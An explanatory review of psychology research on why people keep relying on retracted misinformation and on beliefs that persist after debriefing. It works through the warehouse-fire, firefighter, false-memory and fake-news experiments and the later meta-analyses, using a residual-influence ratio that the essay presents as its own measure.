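# The continued influence of retracted misinformation, and whether a change of belief can be undone

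## How researchers test whether a correction works

The continued influence effect is people's tendency to keep relying on a claim after learning that it was false. Someone who hears that a warehouse burned because of carelessly stored paint, and then hears that there was no paint, will often still mention paint to explain the thick smoke. Psychologists have studied the effect since the late 1980s, mostly with short invented news stories. An older line of research, on belief perseverance, concerns beliefs that survive after the evidence for them turns out to be worthless. Both bear on whether a later statement can undo a change of belief caused by an earlier one.

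A person may mention paint without ever having heard the false report. The continued influence effect is therefore defined as relying on a retracted claim in later judgments more than people who never heard it do.

### The warehouse fire

The classic test uses a story about a fire at a stationery warehouse, from an experiment that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow published in 1988. Participants read the story as a series of short messages. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) gives one version in full. In it, a fire captain suggests that a short circuit in the wiring of a closet started the fire. A police investigator then passes on reports that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Further messages describe thick, oily smoke, intense heat, explosions, and toxic fumes that put two firefighters in hospital. Near the end, the same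 investigator reports that the closet had been empty before the fire.

Wilkes and Leatherbarrow compared people who had read both the report and its correction with people who had never read about the paint and cylinders. Those who had read the correction still gave more answers that named or fitted those materials, even though they knew the report had been corrected. This happened whether the correction repeated the false detail or only alluded to it.

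Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave a modified version to 64 undergraduates at the University of Michigan. The booklet had thirteen messages, one to a page, and participants could not turn back to earlier pages. Two of the three groups read in the fifth message that the closet contained paint and gas cylinders. One of these groups read the correction in the sixth message, and the other read it in the twelfth. The third group read in the fifth message that the closet was empty, and nothing later contradicted it.

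After reading, everyone wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and then answered a questionnaire. Ten questions asked for facts from the story. Ten others required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. A coder who did not know which group each participant was in counted the answers consistent with flammable goods having been stored carelessly. On average, people who had read the late correction gave 3.5 such answers, those who had read the immediate one gave 4.0, and those who had never read about the materials gave 1.3.

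Forgetting the correction does not explain the gap. Everyone in the late-correction group recalled it, as did about 91% of the immediate-correction group, and the pattern stayed the same when Johnson and Seifert excluded the participants who did not.

Surprisingly, the immediate correction had no advantage over the later one. Earlier researchers had suspected that people draw conclusions from a false claim while they still believe it, then fail to find and revise them all. But readers who learned of the mistake one page later had little time to draw any. *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), on which much later work builds, also found in two experiments that participants who received an immediate correction made as many inferences from the misinformation as those who received a later one.

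### Kinds of correction

Misinformation here means a false or unfounded claim that a person received as true, whether or not the speaker meant to deceive. In the fire story, the misinformation is the report of paint and gas cylinders in the closet, though nothing suggests that the investigator lied.

A retraction, such as "The closet was empty," is a statement that an earlier claim was false or baseless, given without further evidence. A refutation also gives reasons or evidence against the claim. None of the experiments described above includes one, but an invented example is that the closet was empty and the night guard had photographed it an hour before the alarm. An alternative explanation is a correction that gives a different cause for the event. In the one Johnson and Seifert wrote for their 1993 study, firefighters find gasoline-soaked rags and several emptied steel drums in the storage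 hall, which suggests arson.

A bare retraction is odd in ordinary conversation. Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994) point out in *The Implications of Corrections* that listeners expect speakers to say only what is true and relevant. Someone who asserts something and then denies it seems to break that expectation, so the listener may look for an interpretation in which both statements make sense. Part of what the fire experiments measure could therefore be a reaction to this odd pair of messages. A refutation or an alternative explanation gives the listener more information for making sense of the correction.

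### Two comparison groups and a yardstick

The figure of 3.5 answers about flammable goods is hard to interpret without a comparison. Participants who never read about the paint, called the never-told group, still scored 1.3. A story with explosions and toxic fumes can lead readers to guess that something flammable was there, and the coder also counted general remarks about carelessness. The never-told group's score is what we would expect if a correction completely reversed the effect of the misinformation.

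To measure how much a correction achieved, researchers also need an uncorrected group, which receives the misinformation but no correction. The 1992 experiment had no such group. Its corrected readers clearly did not return to the level of readers who were never told the misinformation. But without the correction they might have scored 9, in which case it removed most of the misinformation's effect, or 4, in which case it removed very little.

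With both groups in hand, one can work out what share of the misinformation's effect is left. Call this share the residual influence, r:

r = (corrected − never-told) / (uncorrected − never-told)

Suppose that average agreement with a false claim, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 20 in the never-told group, 60 in the uncorrected group and 40 in the corrected group. The misinformation raised agreement by 40 points and 20 of them remain after the correction, so r is 20/40, or 0.5. An r of 0 means full reversal, and an r of 1 means the correction had no effect. If r is below 0, people believe the claim less after the correction than if they had never heard it. If r is above 1, they believe it more than if it had not been corrected.

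This r is a measure adopted here to put different experiments on one scale, and is not a standard statistic in the field. When the misinformation had little effect, the denominator is small, so small differences in the data can change r a lot. It also describes group averages, so an r of 0.5 could mean that everyone went halfway back, or that half the people went all the way back and the rest didn't move.

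The 1993 study by Johnson and Seifert included groups that read no correction, so its counts allow a rough calculation. In the second of its two experiments, 81 students each read one of four versions of the story.

| What participants read | Inferences about flammable goods | Direct references to paint or cylinders |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Misinformation, then a bare retraction | 4.14 | 3.71 |
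| Misinformation, then a retraction and the arson evidence | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Arson evidence only, closet empty throughout | 2.10 | 0.29 |

Based on the inference counts, r is about 0.92 for the retraction alone and about 0.23 for the retraction with an alternative explanation. The best-known practical result of this early work is that people give up a false cause much more readily when they have another to replace it.

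The results look different in the last column, which counts references to the paint or cylinders, in either memory test, that participants made without noting that the information had been withdrawn. Here r is about 1.08 for the bare retraction and 0.93 for the alternative explanation, so the arson story hardly helped. An r of 1.08 from groups of around twenty people is no evidence that the retraction backfired. But the same participants appear almost fully corrected on one measure and barely corrected on the other, so any claim about how well a correction worked has to specify the measure.

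The groups also do not match perfectly. The bottom row is the right baseline for the readers who got the arson evidence, since they differ from that group only in having read the misinformation and its retraction. It is a poor baseline for the bare-retraction readers, who read nothing about rags or drums. The two values of r are therefore approximations.

### What the comparison leaves open

Even a well-chosen never-told group differs from the others in not having read the words "paint" and "gas cylinders", and perhaps the words alone suggest the idea. Johnson and Seifert tested this with 61 students in the first experiment of the 1993 study. One group read that the closet was empty and that the alarm had come from the manager of a shop across the street which sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Four in five of these readers could later say what the shop sold, but the group averaged only 1.13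 inferences about flammable goods. Readers of the retracted closet report averaged 3.40, so merely mentioning the materials does not seem to be enough to prompt these inferences. Uncorrected readers averaged 3.88, which was not significantly more than the 3.40 after a retraction. With the shop group as the baseline, r is about 0.83.

In the same experiment, about 65% of participants across all three groups made at least one direct reference to the flammable materials without taking it back. But when Johnson and Seifert asked them outright what was responsible for the fire, in a recall test right after the reading, only 13% named those materials. People may use the materials to explain the fumes without believing, on reflection, that they caused the fire.

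In *(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation*, a doctoral thesis on the method, Connor Desai (2018) argues that the questions may draw out some of these answers. A participant who is asked what caused the toxic fumes, and has read about only one possible cause, may name it because the experimenter seems to want an answer. Researchers have also set no threshold for how many such answers amount to continued influence. Connor Desai also tried a new control group, whose members read about the paint and cylinders only in the correction, which said that the closet reportedly containing them had been empty, and they still referred to the materials.

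The interpretation of this result is disputed. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, note that this control group referred to the materials as often as people who had read the original claim and its correction. This could mean that the correction had removed the claim's influence entirely. But readers who learn that a closet "reportedly" held paint have learned that somebody reported paint there. They received the misinformation and the retraction in one sentence, so it is doubtful that they belong in a group meant to represent people who were never told the claim.

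Laurent and colleagues ran a close replication of the older design in French, online, with 21 people in the corrected group and 23 who read from the start that the closet was empty. They replaced the open questions with six multiple-choice ones. For each, participants spread ten points over four possible answers, one of which fitted the misinformation. Corrected readers gave those answers 21.7 points in total and the other group gave them 15.8; an even spread would give 15. The difference is 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 that Laurent and colleagues cite for the original experiment, and with so few people the confidence interval is wide, from 0.08 to 1.29. The effect appeared again in another language and with answers that nobody had to code. However, there was no uncorrected group, and r remains unknown.

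Many recent studies use agreement ratings instead of counting remarks. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) had 435 people read about a waterworks that shut down after fish died. In the story, a company was suspected of dumping chemicals and then cleared. Participants later rated statements that fitted the original accusation. All eight groups read both the accusation and its retraction, because the study aimed to compare more and less credible sources. The design suits that aim well, but it cannot measure what share of the accusation's effect survived.

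### What a correction ought to do

So far the target has been the beliefs of the never-told group, on the assumption that a good reasoner who accepts a retraction will end up believing what that group believes. Checking this assumption requires a standard for how far evidence should move a belief, and the usual standard is Bayes' rule.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

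posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is what a person believes before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is what that person should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose a reader knows everything in the fire story except the messages about the closet and, based on the oily smoke and the explosions, gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that carelessly stored flammable goods fed the fire. The prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The investigator then reports paint and gas cylinders in the closet. If such a report is nine times as probable when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, the posterior odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69.

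The reader who moves from 0.2 to 0.69 has made no mistake, since the report was good evidence when it came. Then the investigator withdraws the report, and the reader believes the withdrawal. To bring the odds from 2.25 back to 0.25, the withdrawal must have a likelihood ratio of one ninth. If it is weaker than that, the reader will stay above 0.2 and r will be greater than 0, with no error in the reasoning. The retraction in the fire story might well be stronger and take the reader below 0.2, because it adds that the closet was empty. The comparison in those experiments is still fair, since the never-told readers also had that information. The target would be different in a study whose never-told group heard nothing about the closet.

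There are thus two things to find out about someone who has accepted a retraction: should the probability be 0.2 again, and is it?

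## Belief perseverance after debriefing

Experiments on belief perseverance make it easier to say what someone ought to believe, because the evidence turns out to be worthless. Typically, participants receive a score on a test, form a view of their own ability, and then learn that the experimenter chose the score before they started. An able person was as likely to get that score as someone with no ability, so the score's likelihood ratio is 1. Anyone who accepts the disclosure should therefore return to what they believed before seeing it.

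In psychology experiments, debriefing means telling participants afterwards that what they heard was false. American ethics boards require debriefing statements, perhaps because they assume these undo the effects of the deception. According to *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (2024), there is little evidence on whether the statements do.

### Scores fixed in advance

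*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports the classic demonstration. Participants tried to tell authentic suicide notes from fake ones, which the experimenters presented as a test of social sensitivity and empathy. The experimenters told each participant, at random, that they had done well or badly, and later explained that this result had been fixed in advance. Participants then rated their own ability and predicted how well they would do at the task in future.

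The two experiments included 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. In the second experiment, observers watched each participant receive the feedback and overheard the debriefing. After an outcome debriefing, which discloses only that the feedback was false, both participants and observers still judged the participants' ability largely by that feedback.

The observers are important because they had no pride at stake. If people keep believing a false score only to protect their self-image, observers should easily stop believing it. Wishful thinking also poorly explains why participants who had "failed" still rated themselves low.

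Some participants received a process debriefing instead, in which the experimenter also discussed how impressions tend to outlast the evidence for them. This generally removed the false self-perceptions. The result is hopeful but hard to interpret. A participant who has just heard that people irrationally keep believing such scores knows which answer would look irrational, and may adjust her rating without changing her mind.

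The closest thing to a replication of the 1975 experiments is a 2007 study by McFarland, Cheam and Buehler, who called it a replication and extension. They revised the debriefing to explain how the false feedback worked. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) count this among the revisions that tend to remove the effects of false feedback better than a standard debriefing does. There appears to be no large, preregistered replication of the 1975 experiments, although they are often cited.

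A revised outcome debriefing also failed in a different setting. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (2024) describes an experiment with Cyberball, a computer game in which the other players include or exclude the participant. Excluded participants were in a worse mood than included ones, and the debriefing did not remove the difference. This is weak evidence about beliefs, because someone can fully accept that the exclusion was staged and still feel bad.

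### Two invented firefighters

A person's view of her own ability might be a special case. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) studied beliefs about whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters, a general question in which their participants had little personal stake.

Participants read deliberately thin evidence about two fictitious firefighters, one successful and one not. They saw how each had responded to five dilemmas, each with a risky and a cautious option. For half the participants the successful firefighter was the risk-taker, and for the other half he was the cautious one.

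The first experiment had 70 Stanford undergraduates. Sixty of them read the cases and wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found. Forty of these sixty then read a debriefing, which disclosed that the experimenters had invented the information to fit a randomly assigned relationship and did not know the true one. The other ten of the 70 never learned how either firefighter had turned out and served as the never-told group.

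Everyone then estimated what percentage of risky choices superior and unsuccessful firefighters would make on five new dilemmas. The belief score is the estimate for superior firefighters minus the estimate for unsuccessful ones, so it is positive if the participant expects risk-takers to do better. The never-told group averaged 19.4. Without a debriefing, participants averaged 41.8 after the cases that favoured risk and −10.9 after the cases that favoured caution. With a debriefing, the averages were 31.7 and −5.5.

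Because the two sets of cases pushed people in opposite directions, one can estimate the residual influence from the gap between them. The never-told average would be subtracted from both groups, so it cancels out:

r = (31.7 − (−5.5)) / (41.8 − (−10.9)) = 37.2 / 52.7 ≈ 0.71

About seven tenths of the effect of two made-up cases remained after the debriefing. The reduction was not statistically significant, and Anderson and colleagues wrote that the theories had survived "virtually intact". That wording is too strong, because with only ten people in each undebriefed group, the experiment could easily miss a real reduction of three tenths.

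The participants appear to have believed the debriefing. When Anderson and colleagues interviewed them afterwards, all of them could describe it accurately, and none voiced any suspicion that it was untrue. They just thought that the relationship they had studied happened to be the real one. One of them, who had read the cases favouring risk, even warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative."

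The participants' reasoning is also harder to defend because the two groups kept opposite beliefs, and the true relationship can't be both more positive and more negative than people would otherwise have thought. Anderson and colleagues do grant that keeping such a belief can sometimes be reasonable, for instance if the invented cases remind someone of good evidence.

### Explanations that outlive their evidence

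Anderson and colleagues proposed that people invent an explanation for what they have seen, and that the explanation does not depend on the evidence that prompted it. They give the example of a scientist who has worked out why early humans might have lived in a certain region. If the fossils found there prove worthless, the reasons for living there are as good as before, and the scientist will still think it likely that early humans lived there.

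People can easily think of such reasons in either direction when the example is firefighters. Participants who saw the risk-taker succeed often described a man who faced the fire while a timid colleague stood by. Those who saw the cautious man succeed described someone who weighed the dangers first while his rival rushed in and endangered everyone. Both explanations remain plausible after participants learn that the two original firefighters were invented.

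If this is right, writing an explanation should make the belief harder to undo. The second experiment tested this with 60 participants in six groups of ten. They read the same cases, but this time only some had to explain the relationship before the debriefing. The scores below are again for the five new dilemmas.

| What participants did | Cases favouring risk | Cases favouring caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
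| No explanation, no debriefing | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Explanation, then debriefing | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| No explanation, debriefing | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

By the same calculation, r is about 0.84 for people who wrote an explanation and 0.45 for those who did not. It is also higher with an explanation on the other two measures. For estimates about the whole risk test, r is about 0.67 with an explanation and 0.48 without, though the effect of explaining was not significant on that measure alone. For predictions about four new trainees, r is about 0.73 with an explanation and 0.15 without.

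The design has no group that wrote an explanation but was not debriefed, so we don't know how strongly people believed in the relationship after explaining it and before hearing that it was baseless. Explaining may have strengthened the belief, in which case a debriefing of ordinary effectiveness would have left more of it in place, and 0.84 is too high. Either way, people who had explained the relationship ended up further from where they started, which is what matters in practice.

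The explanations people wrote may also have mattered. In the first experiment, some participants gave a general reason why risk-taking or caution would help, while others only pointed out that the better firefighter had made more risky or more cautious choices. Those who gave a general reason kept more of the belief after the debriefing. This fits the theory well, since only a general reason still applies once the cases have been discredited. However, participants chose what to write, and the same correlation was weaker and not significant in the second experiment.

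Explaining on request does not fully account for belief perseverance, since people who never had to write anything still kept some of the belief. They may have thought up explanations anyway, which is hard to rule out.

Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff found a result that is harder to explain in *The Transparency of Denial* (1985). They told participants before the task that the feedback would be false, but it still influenced their judgments. These participants never had a reason to think the feedback was real, so they had no real success or failure to explain. This can perhaps be reconciled with the theory. Anderson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explaining a merely possible event in someone's life made people think it more likely, so imagining how one might have succeeded may be enough. But then the process no longer requires anyone to believe the false evidence, even briefly.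 A simpler possibility is that hearing "you did well" makes people think of success, even if they have been told the feedback is false.

The theory also suggests that if an explanation sustains a belief, thinking of reasons for the opposite should weaken it. Anderson and colleagues proposed this remedy in 1980 but did not test it. Other researchers have since used the firefighter material repeatedly and again produced beliefs that survive a retraction. In one recent case, *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023), participants read a research summary and two case studies, then learned that all of it was invented. The experiment tested two remedies, training people to be aware of the bias and giving them counter-speech, and its title presents both as effective. However, all of the misinformation favoured risk-taking, so the design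 lacks the comparison between opposite beliefs that made the 1980 experiments convincing.

### Naming the false detail

In the experiments above, participants knew which information was false. Debriefings in memory research are often vaguer. Greenspan and Loftus showed students a 45-second video in which a thief steals a wallet while a woman in a gray jacket shouts at the victim. Some students then answered leading questions that mentioned a red jacket and a stolen camera. In the typical debriefing, students learned that the study had contained misinformation and why, but not which details were false.

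In the first study, with 373 students, this debriefing left a detectable effect five days later. Of those who had accepted the red jacket, 75% chose it again, and 63% of those who had accepted the camera did the same.

The second study had 439 students. Some received no debriefing, while others received an enhanced debriefing that explained how memory errors arise, assured students that such errors are normal, and identified the camera as false. It did not mention the jacket. The table shows how many of the misled students who initially gave the false answer repeated it about eight days later.

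| Debriefing | Still chose the camera | Still chose the red jacket |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 77% |
| Typical | 65% | 78% |
| Enhanced | 18% | 74% |

After the enhanced debriefing, the misled students showed no remaining effect for the camera compared with students who had never read the leading questions. For the jacket, the effect was about as strong as with no debriefing. The general lesson about memory therefore had no measurable effect on a false detail that the debriefing didn't name. This qualifies the good result for process debriefing in 1975, because those participants already knew which feedback to disregard.

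*Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) cites a review finding that fewer than a quarter of misinformation papers from the preceding six years reported a debriefing about the specific falsehoods used.

### Fake news after a week and after six months

The results for fake news are encouraging when the debriefing is specific. In May 2020, Greene and Murphy recruited readers of an Irish news site and showed them four true stories about COVID-19 and two invented ones. One invented story linked the designers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy notorious for its use of Facebook data. The other claimed that heavy coffee drinkers had milder symptoms. At the end, participants saw the invented stories again with a statement that the researchers had made them up, along with correct information on the topic.

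A week later, 1,547 people returned and saw all four fake stories, two of them for the first time. The rate at which people claimed to remember a fake event had fallen from 12% to 7.25%. The average truth rating, on a scale of 0 to 100, had fallen from about 29 to 21. Greene and Murphy did not want to leave anyone uncorrected during a pandemic, so there was no uncorrected group and we can't calculate r. But each fake story was new to half the participants, who serve as a rough never-told group.

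People were more likely to report remembering a story they had seen and then heard debunked than one that was new to them. For a story about a dangerous vaccine, the figures were 7.1% and 2.1%. Yet they rated the debunked stories as less true than the new ones, at 18.9 against 22.1, so the correction slightly more than reversed any effect of exposure on belief. Those who had read the coffee story also planned to drink very slightly less coffee than those who had not, but the other three stories had no such effect on plans.

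After the debriefing at the end of the follow-up, about 22% still said they believed the contact-tracing story, compared with 5% to 7% for the other three stories. They had just read that it was made up, half of them for the second time. Perhaps they were already worried about the app, and the story was only one of several reasons.

In *Fool Me Twice*, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020) followed up 630 participants after six months. In the week before Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum, these participants had read fabricated stories about campaigners and were then told in a debriefing that the stories were false. At follow-up, 14% claimed to remember a story about illegal campaign posters, down from 24% originally. Among 474 people who had never taken part in the fake-news study, 21% claimed to remember it.

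This looks like another overshoot, and Murphy and colleagues rightly take it as evidence that the study did no lasting harm. But the same survey included a new fake story about Facebook, which nobody had corrected, and 9% of returning participants claimed to remember it, compared with 16% of new recruits. The difference is seven percentage points for both the corrected story and the new one, so a general wariness about the researchers' headlines could explain all of it. Such wariness may also make people less likely to remember true stories. Only 15% of returning participants remembered a true story about comments by the Pope, compared with 25% of new recruits, although the two groups did equally well on a better-known true event.

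### Memories that people no longer believe

Implanted childhood memories should be a harder test, since people spend weeks building them up. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, gave 123 people a false account of getting lost in a shopping centre at about age five, written around real details from a relative. Participants wrote down what they could remember and discussed the event in two interviews. By the end, 17 (14%) said they remembered it, and a further 64 (52%) said they believed it had happened.

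The interviewer then revealed that the researchers had made the event up. Right afterwards, only eight people (7%) still believed it had happened, but 13 (11%) still reported a memory of it, and nine of those 13 said they did not believe it. Three days later, among the 101 who answered a follow-up survey, six reported a memory of the event and eight believed it had happened. The study had no group that went without a debriefing, but few beliefs are likely to disappear within minutes on their own. The immediate answers are weaker evidence because participants gave them to the person who had just corrected them. The follow-up came from a researcher who had not interviewed anyone, which makes the low rate of belief more credible.

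Debriefing often leaves what psychologists call a nonbelieved memory, a mental image that feels like a memory of an event the person accepts never happened. Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, produced such memories by showing people doctored videos of themselves performing simple actions. Debriefing undermined people's belief that they had performed the actions, but memory-like traces remained.

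A few participants in the shopping-centre study still believed that they had got lost as children. Of the eight who believed this right after the debriefing, four thought that their relative was mistaken. Another said of the event, "it's just the whole scene, it makes sense." This fits the explanation theory, though Greene and colleagues point out that some of these participants may really have got lost.

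Debriefing has been less successful in other studies of implanted memories. Greenspan and Loftus cite an experiment in which nearly 40% of schoolchildren still strongly endorsed a false memory of choking on candy or being abducted by a UFO after the debriefing. Greene and colleagues describe work by Oeberst and others, who reminded adults that memories can come from photographs or family stories and explained how memory reconstructs the past. After heavy suggestion, these interventions reduced the rate of false memories from 56% to 23%, but about 60% still accepted that the events had happened. A year later, after a full debriefing, about a quarter still remembered or accepted them.

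### How perseverance differs from continued influence

In the experiments on self-perception and on firefighters, the debriefing discredits the evidence for a belief without showing that the belief is false. A participant who learns that her score was random might still be good at recognizing authentic suicide notes, and thinking so contradicts nothing she has been told. In the warehouse story, the correction contradicts the claim itself, since participants learn that the closet was empty. Someone who still attributes the fumes to paint is relying on a claim they have been told is false.

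The measures also differ. Perseverance researchers usually ask about the belief directly, such as how good the participant is at the task or how well risk-takers perform. The fire experiments relied mostly on indirect questions. People can answer a direct question correctly and still use the false claim when answering indirect ones, as many of Johnson and Seifert's readers did.

Self-image matters in some perseverance experiments, such as those with test scores, but normally not when people read about a fire at a stranger's warehouse. It is not a defining feature of perseverance, though, because beliefs also persevered among the observers in the 1975 experiment and the readers of the firefighter cases, whose self-image was not at stake.

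The fake-news and shopping-centre studies use the word "debriefing", but they correct a specific claim about an event, as continued influence research does. Participants then mostly answer direct questions about that event. The low rates of remaining belief are encouraging for corrections of that kind, but they don't contradict the older findings. In the older studies, participants learned that their test score or the two firefighters they had read about were made up, but not what was true instead.

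## How large the continued influence effect is, and when it does not appear

The corrections described so far removed anywhere from almost none of the misinformation's effect to slightly more than all of it. Several meta-analyses, which combine many experiments to estimate an average effect, have now been done on corrections. Their main results look contradictory, largely because they measure different things.

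### What the pooled estimates measure

Most of these analyses report Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. An experiment with never-told, uncorrected and corrected groups gives three such differences. The misinformation effect is how far the uncorrected group scores above the never-told group. The correction effect is how far the corrected group scores below the uncorrected group. The persistence effect is how far the corrected group still scores above the never-told group. Residual influence, r, is the persistence effect divided by the misinformation effect.

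Chan and colleagues (2017) estimated all three from 52 samples with 6,878 participants. The samples came from 20 experiments in eight research reports, according to *Debunking Study Suggests Ways to Counter Misinformation and Correct ‘Fake News’*, a press release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which was involved in the work. The topics included the warehouse fire, a traffic accident, and the supposed "death panels" in the 2010 American health-care law.

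In another meta-analysis, Walter and Murphy (2018) found a correlation of 0.35 between receiving a correction and believing the misinformation less. In *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2019) found a correlation of −0.05 across 32 studies with 6,527 participants, meaning that, on average, a little of the misinformation's effect remained after correction. One can convert both correlations to d, but neither is the residual influence r.

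| Meta-analysis | Effect | d | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (2017) | Misinformation | 2.41 to 3.08 | 96–99% |
| Chan and colleagues (2017) | Correction | 1.14 to 1.33 | 79–83% |
| Chan and colleagues (2017) | Persistence | 0.75 to 1.06 | 70–77% |
| Walter and Murphy (2018) | Correction | about 0.75 | 70% |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | Persistence | about 0.10 | 53% |

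The last column gives the chance that a random member of the more misinformed group relies on the claim more than a random member of the other group does, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If the groups did not differ, the chance would be 50%.

The 2017 figures allow two rough estimates of r. Dividing the middle of the persistence range by the middle of the misinformation range gives about 0.33. The correction effect is about 45% of the misinformation effect, which implies that r is about 0.55. The two estimates would agree in a single experiment, but they differ here, probably because the three averages include or weight the studies differently. So a correction in these experiments removed between about 45% and 67% of the misinformation's effect.

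The persistence effect is seven to ten times larger in the 2017 analysis than in Walter and Tukachinsky's, partly because the two analyses included different studies. In many laboratory stories the misinformation is the only cause given, so nearly every uncorrected reader uses it, and even a small share of such a large effect is substantial. An average near zero can also include studies with strong persistence if corrections overshot in others. A persistence effect of 0.10 is not enough to calculate r, because it would be a fifth of a misinformation effect of 0.5 but only a twenty-fifth of one of 2.5.

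### When corrections work better

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they are coherent, fit the audience's worldview and come from the source of the misinformation. They work less well if the misinformation came from a credible source, if people had already heard it several times, or if time passed before the correction. Johnson and Seifert found that an immediate correction had no advantage over a late one, but their "late" correction came only a few pages after the false report, so the experiment provides little evidence about delays of days or weeks.

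In the 2017 analysis, misinformation persisted more when people had generated reasons to support it, as in the firefighter experiments. More detailed corrections were associated with larger correction effects, but also with larger persistence effects. This does not necessarily mean that detail makes misinformation persist. The correction and persistence effects add up to the misinformation effect, so both will tend to be larger in studies where the misinformation was initially more convincing. The same pattern would appear if researchers wrote more detailed corrections for more convincing claims.

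Walter and Murphy also found that corrections were less effective against real-world misinformation than against claims invented for an experiment. People have often heard real claims repeatedly and from sources they trust, and a single correction in a study has to counteract that earlier exposure.

### A null result that was half a success

A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science did not, on average, succeed. After a correction to the published data, it covers 75 studies and 245 effect sizes and gives a d of 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, attribute the null result to pooling two different kinds of effect. Simmons (2025) made the same objection a few months earlier in *Meaningless Means #4*.

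The analysis counted correction effects as positive and persistence effects as negative, and then averaged them. In the invented example from before, average agreement was 20 in the never-told group, 60 in the uncorrected group and 40 in the corrected group. The correction lowered agreement by 20 points, and 20 points of the misinformation's effect persisted. The average of +20 and −20 is zero, although the correction removed half of the effect. In a complete experiment, a zero on this measure always means that r is 0.5.

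When Simmons separated the two kinds of effect, he found an average correction effect of 0.48 and an average persistence effect of 0.39. If both came from the same experiments, r would be 0.39/(0.39 + 0.48), or about 0.45. But Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, note that only 28% of the experiments provided both effects. Simmons warns against citing either average because the studies differ so much.

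Chan and Albarracín give a slightly lower correction effect of 0.39 because they use a different statistical model. They defend the pooling because they wanted to know whether corrections eliminate a misconception, which is a stricter test than whether corrections reduce it. They also found signs of publication bias. Findings of ineffective corrections seemed to be missing from the correction studies, and findings of weak persistence from the persistence studies. The combined effects showed no consistent sign of bias, which they regard as an advantage of pooling.

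The first of these arguments is a good reason to report the persistence effect, but not to average it with its opposite. The argument from publication bias is also weak, because two sets of studies that lean in opposite directions will look balanced when combined, even if both are biased. Publication bias suggests that the estimates of the correction and persistence effects are both too high, in which case it affects the estimate of r less than it affects either of them.

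The two sides also disagree about how much confusion the average caused. Of 52 citing papers, Butler and colleagues counted 18 that used the average as evidence that corrections of science misinformation have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín counted six in the same set.

### Does a retraction halve references to misinformation?

Papers in this field often state that a simple retraction only halves the number of times people refer to misinformation, compared with people who read no retraction. They usually cite a 2012 review by Lewandowsky and colleagues. The figure describes counts of references in experiments like the warehouse fire, not how many people stop believing a claim or how strongly they still believe it.

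Even for counts of references, r depends on how many references never-told readers make, so halving the count doesn't necessarily mean that r is 0.5. Suppose that uncorrected readers refer to the misinformation four times and corrected readers twice. If never-told readers make no references to it, r is 0.5. If they make one, because the story suggests the idea, r is (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or about 0.33. If they make two, r is 0 and the retraction has worked completely. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the usual finding more safely, as a reduction that often stops short of the level in people who never received the misinformation.

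The figure also varies a lot between experiments. In Johnson and Seifert's 1993 study, a bare retraction hardly lowered the number of inferences about flammable goods. In recent experiments on impressions of a person, a bare retraction removed about 80% or more of the misinformation's effect. So although "about half" is a fair summary of some averages, it poorly predicts how well any particular correction will work.

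### Impressions of a person

Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, ran three experiments with about 300 Americans each. Participants formed an impression of a man called John from 27 short statements, supposedly by his acquaintances. Most were bland, but the thirteenth made a damaging claim. In the first experiment, the claim was that John had an affair with his best friend's wife; in the second, that he kicked his dog hard in the head; and in the third, that he cut down his neighbours' beloved chestnut tree while they were out.

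Another statement was consistent with the claim but did not reveal it. In the second experiment, for example, John and his wife took the dog to the vet because it had a head injury. The nineteenth statement then retracted the claim for one group. A second group read the claim but no retraction, and a third read a neutral statement instead of the claim, so it serves as the never-told group. Everyone rated John's likability from 1 to 7 and answered questions that measured how much they relied on the claim.

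| Claim about John | Likability lost without retraction | Likability lost with retraction | r, likability | r, reliance on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an affair | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Kicked his dog | 1.51 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Cut down the tree | 0.69 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.01 |

Only the dog experiment showed a statistically significant continued influence effect, and it did so on both measures. Mickelberg and colleagues describe the claims in the other two experiments as fully discounted. On likability, however, about a fifth of the effect survived retraction in both of the first two experiments, the affair and the dog. The surviving effect was easier to detect in the dog experiment because the claim that John kicked a dog had damaged his reputation twice as much. The two retractions therefore worked about equally well on this measure, although the one in the affair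 experiment counts as a success and the one in the dog experiment as a failure.

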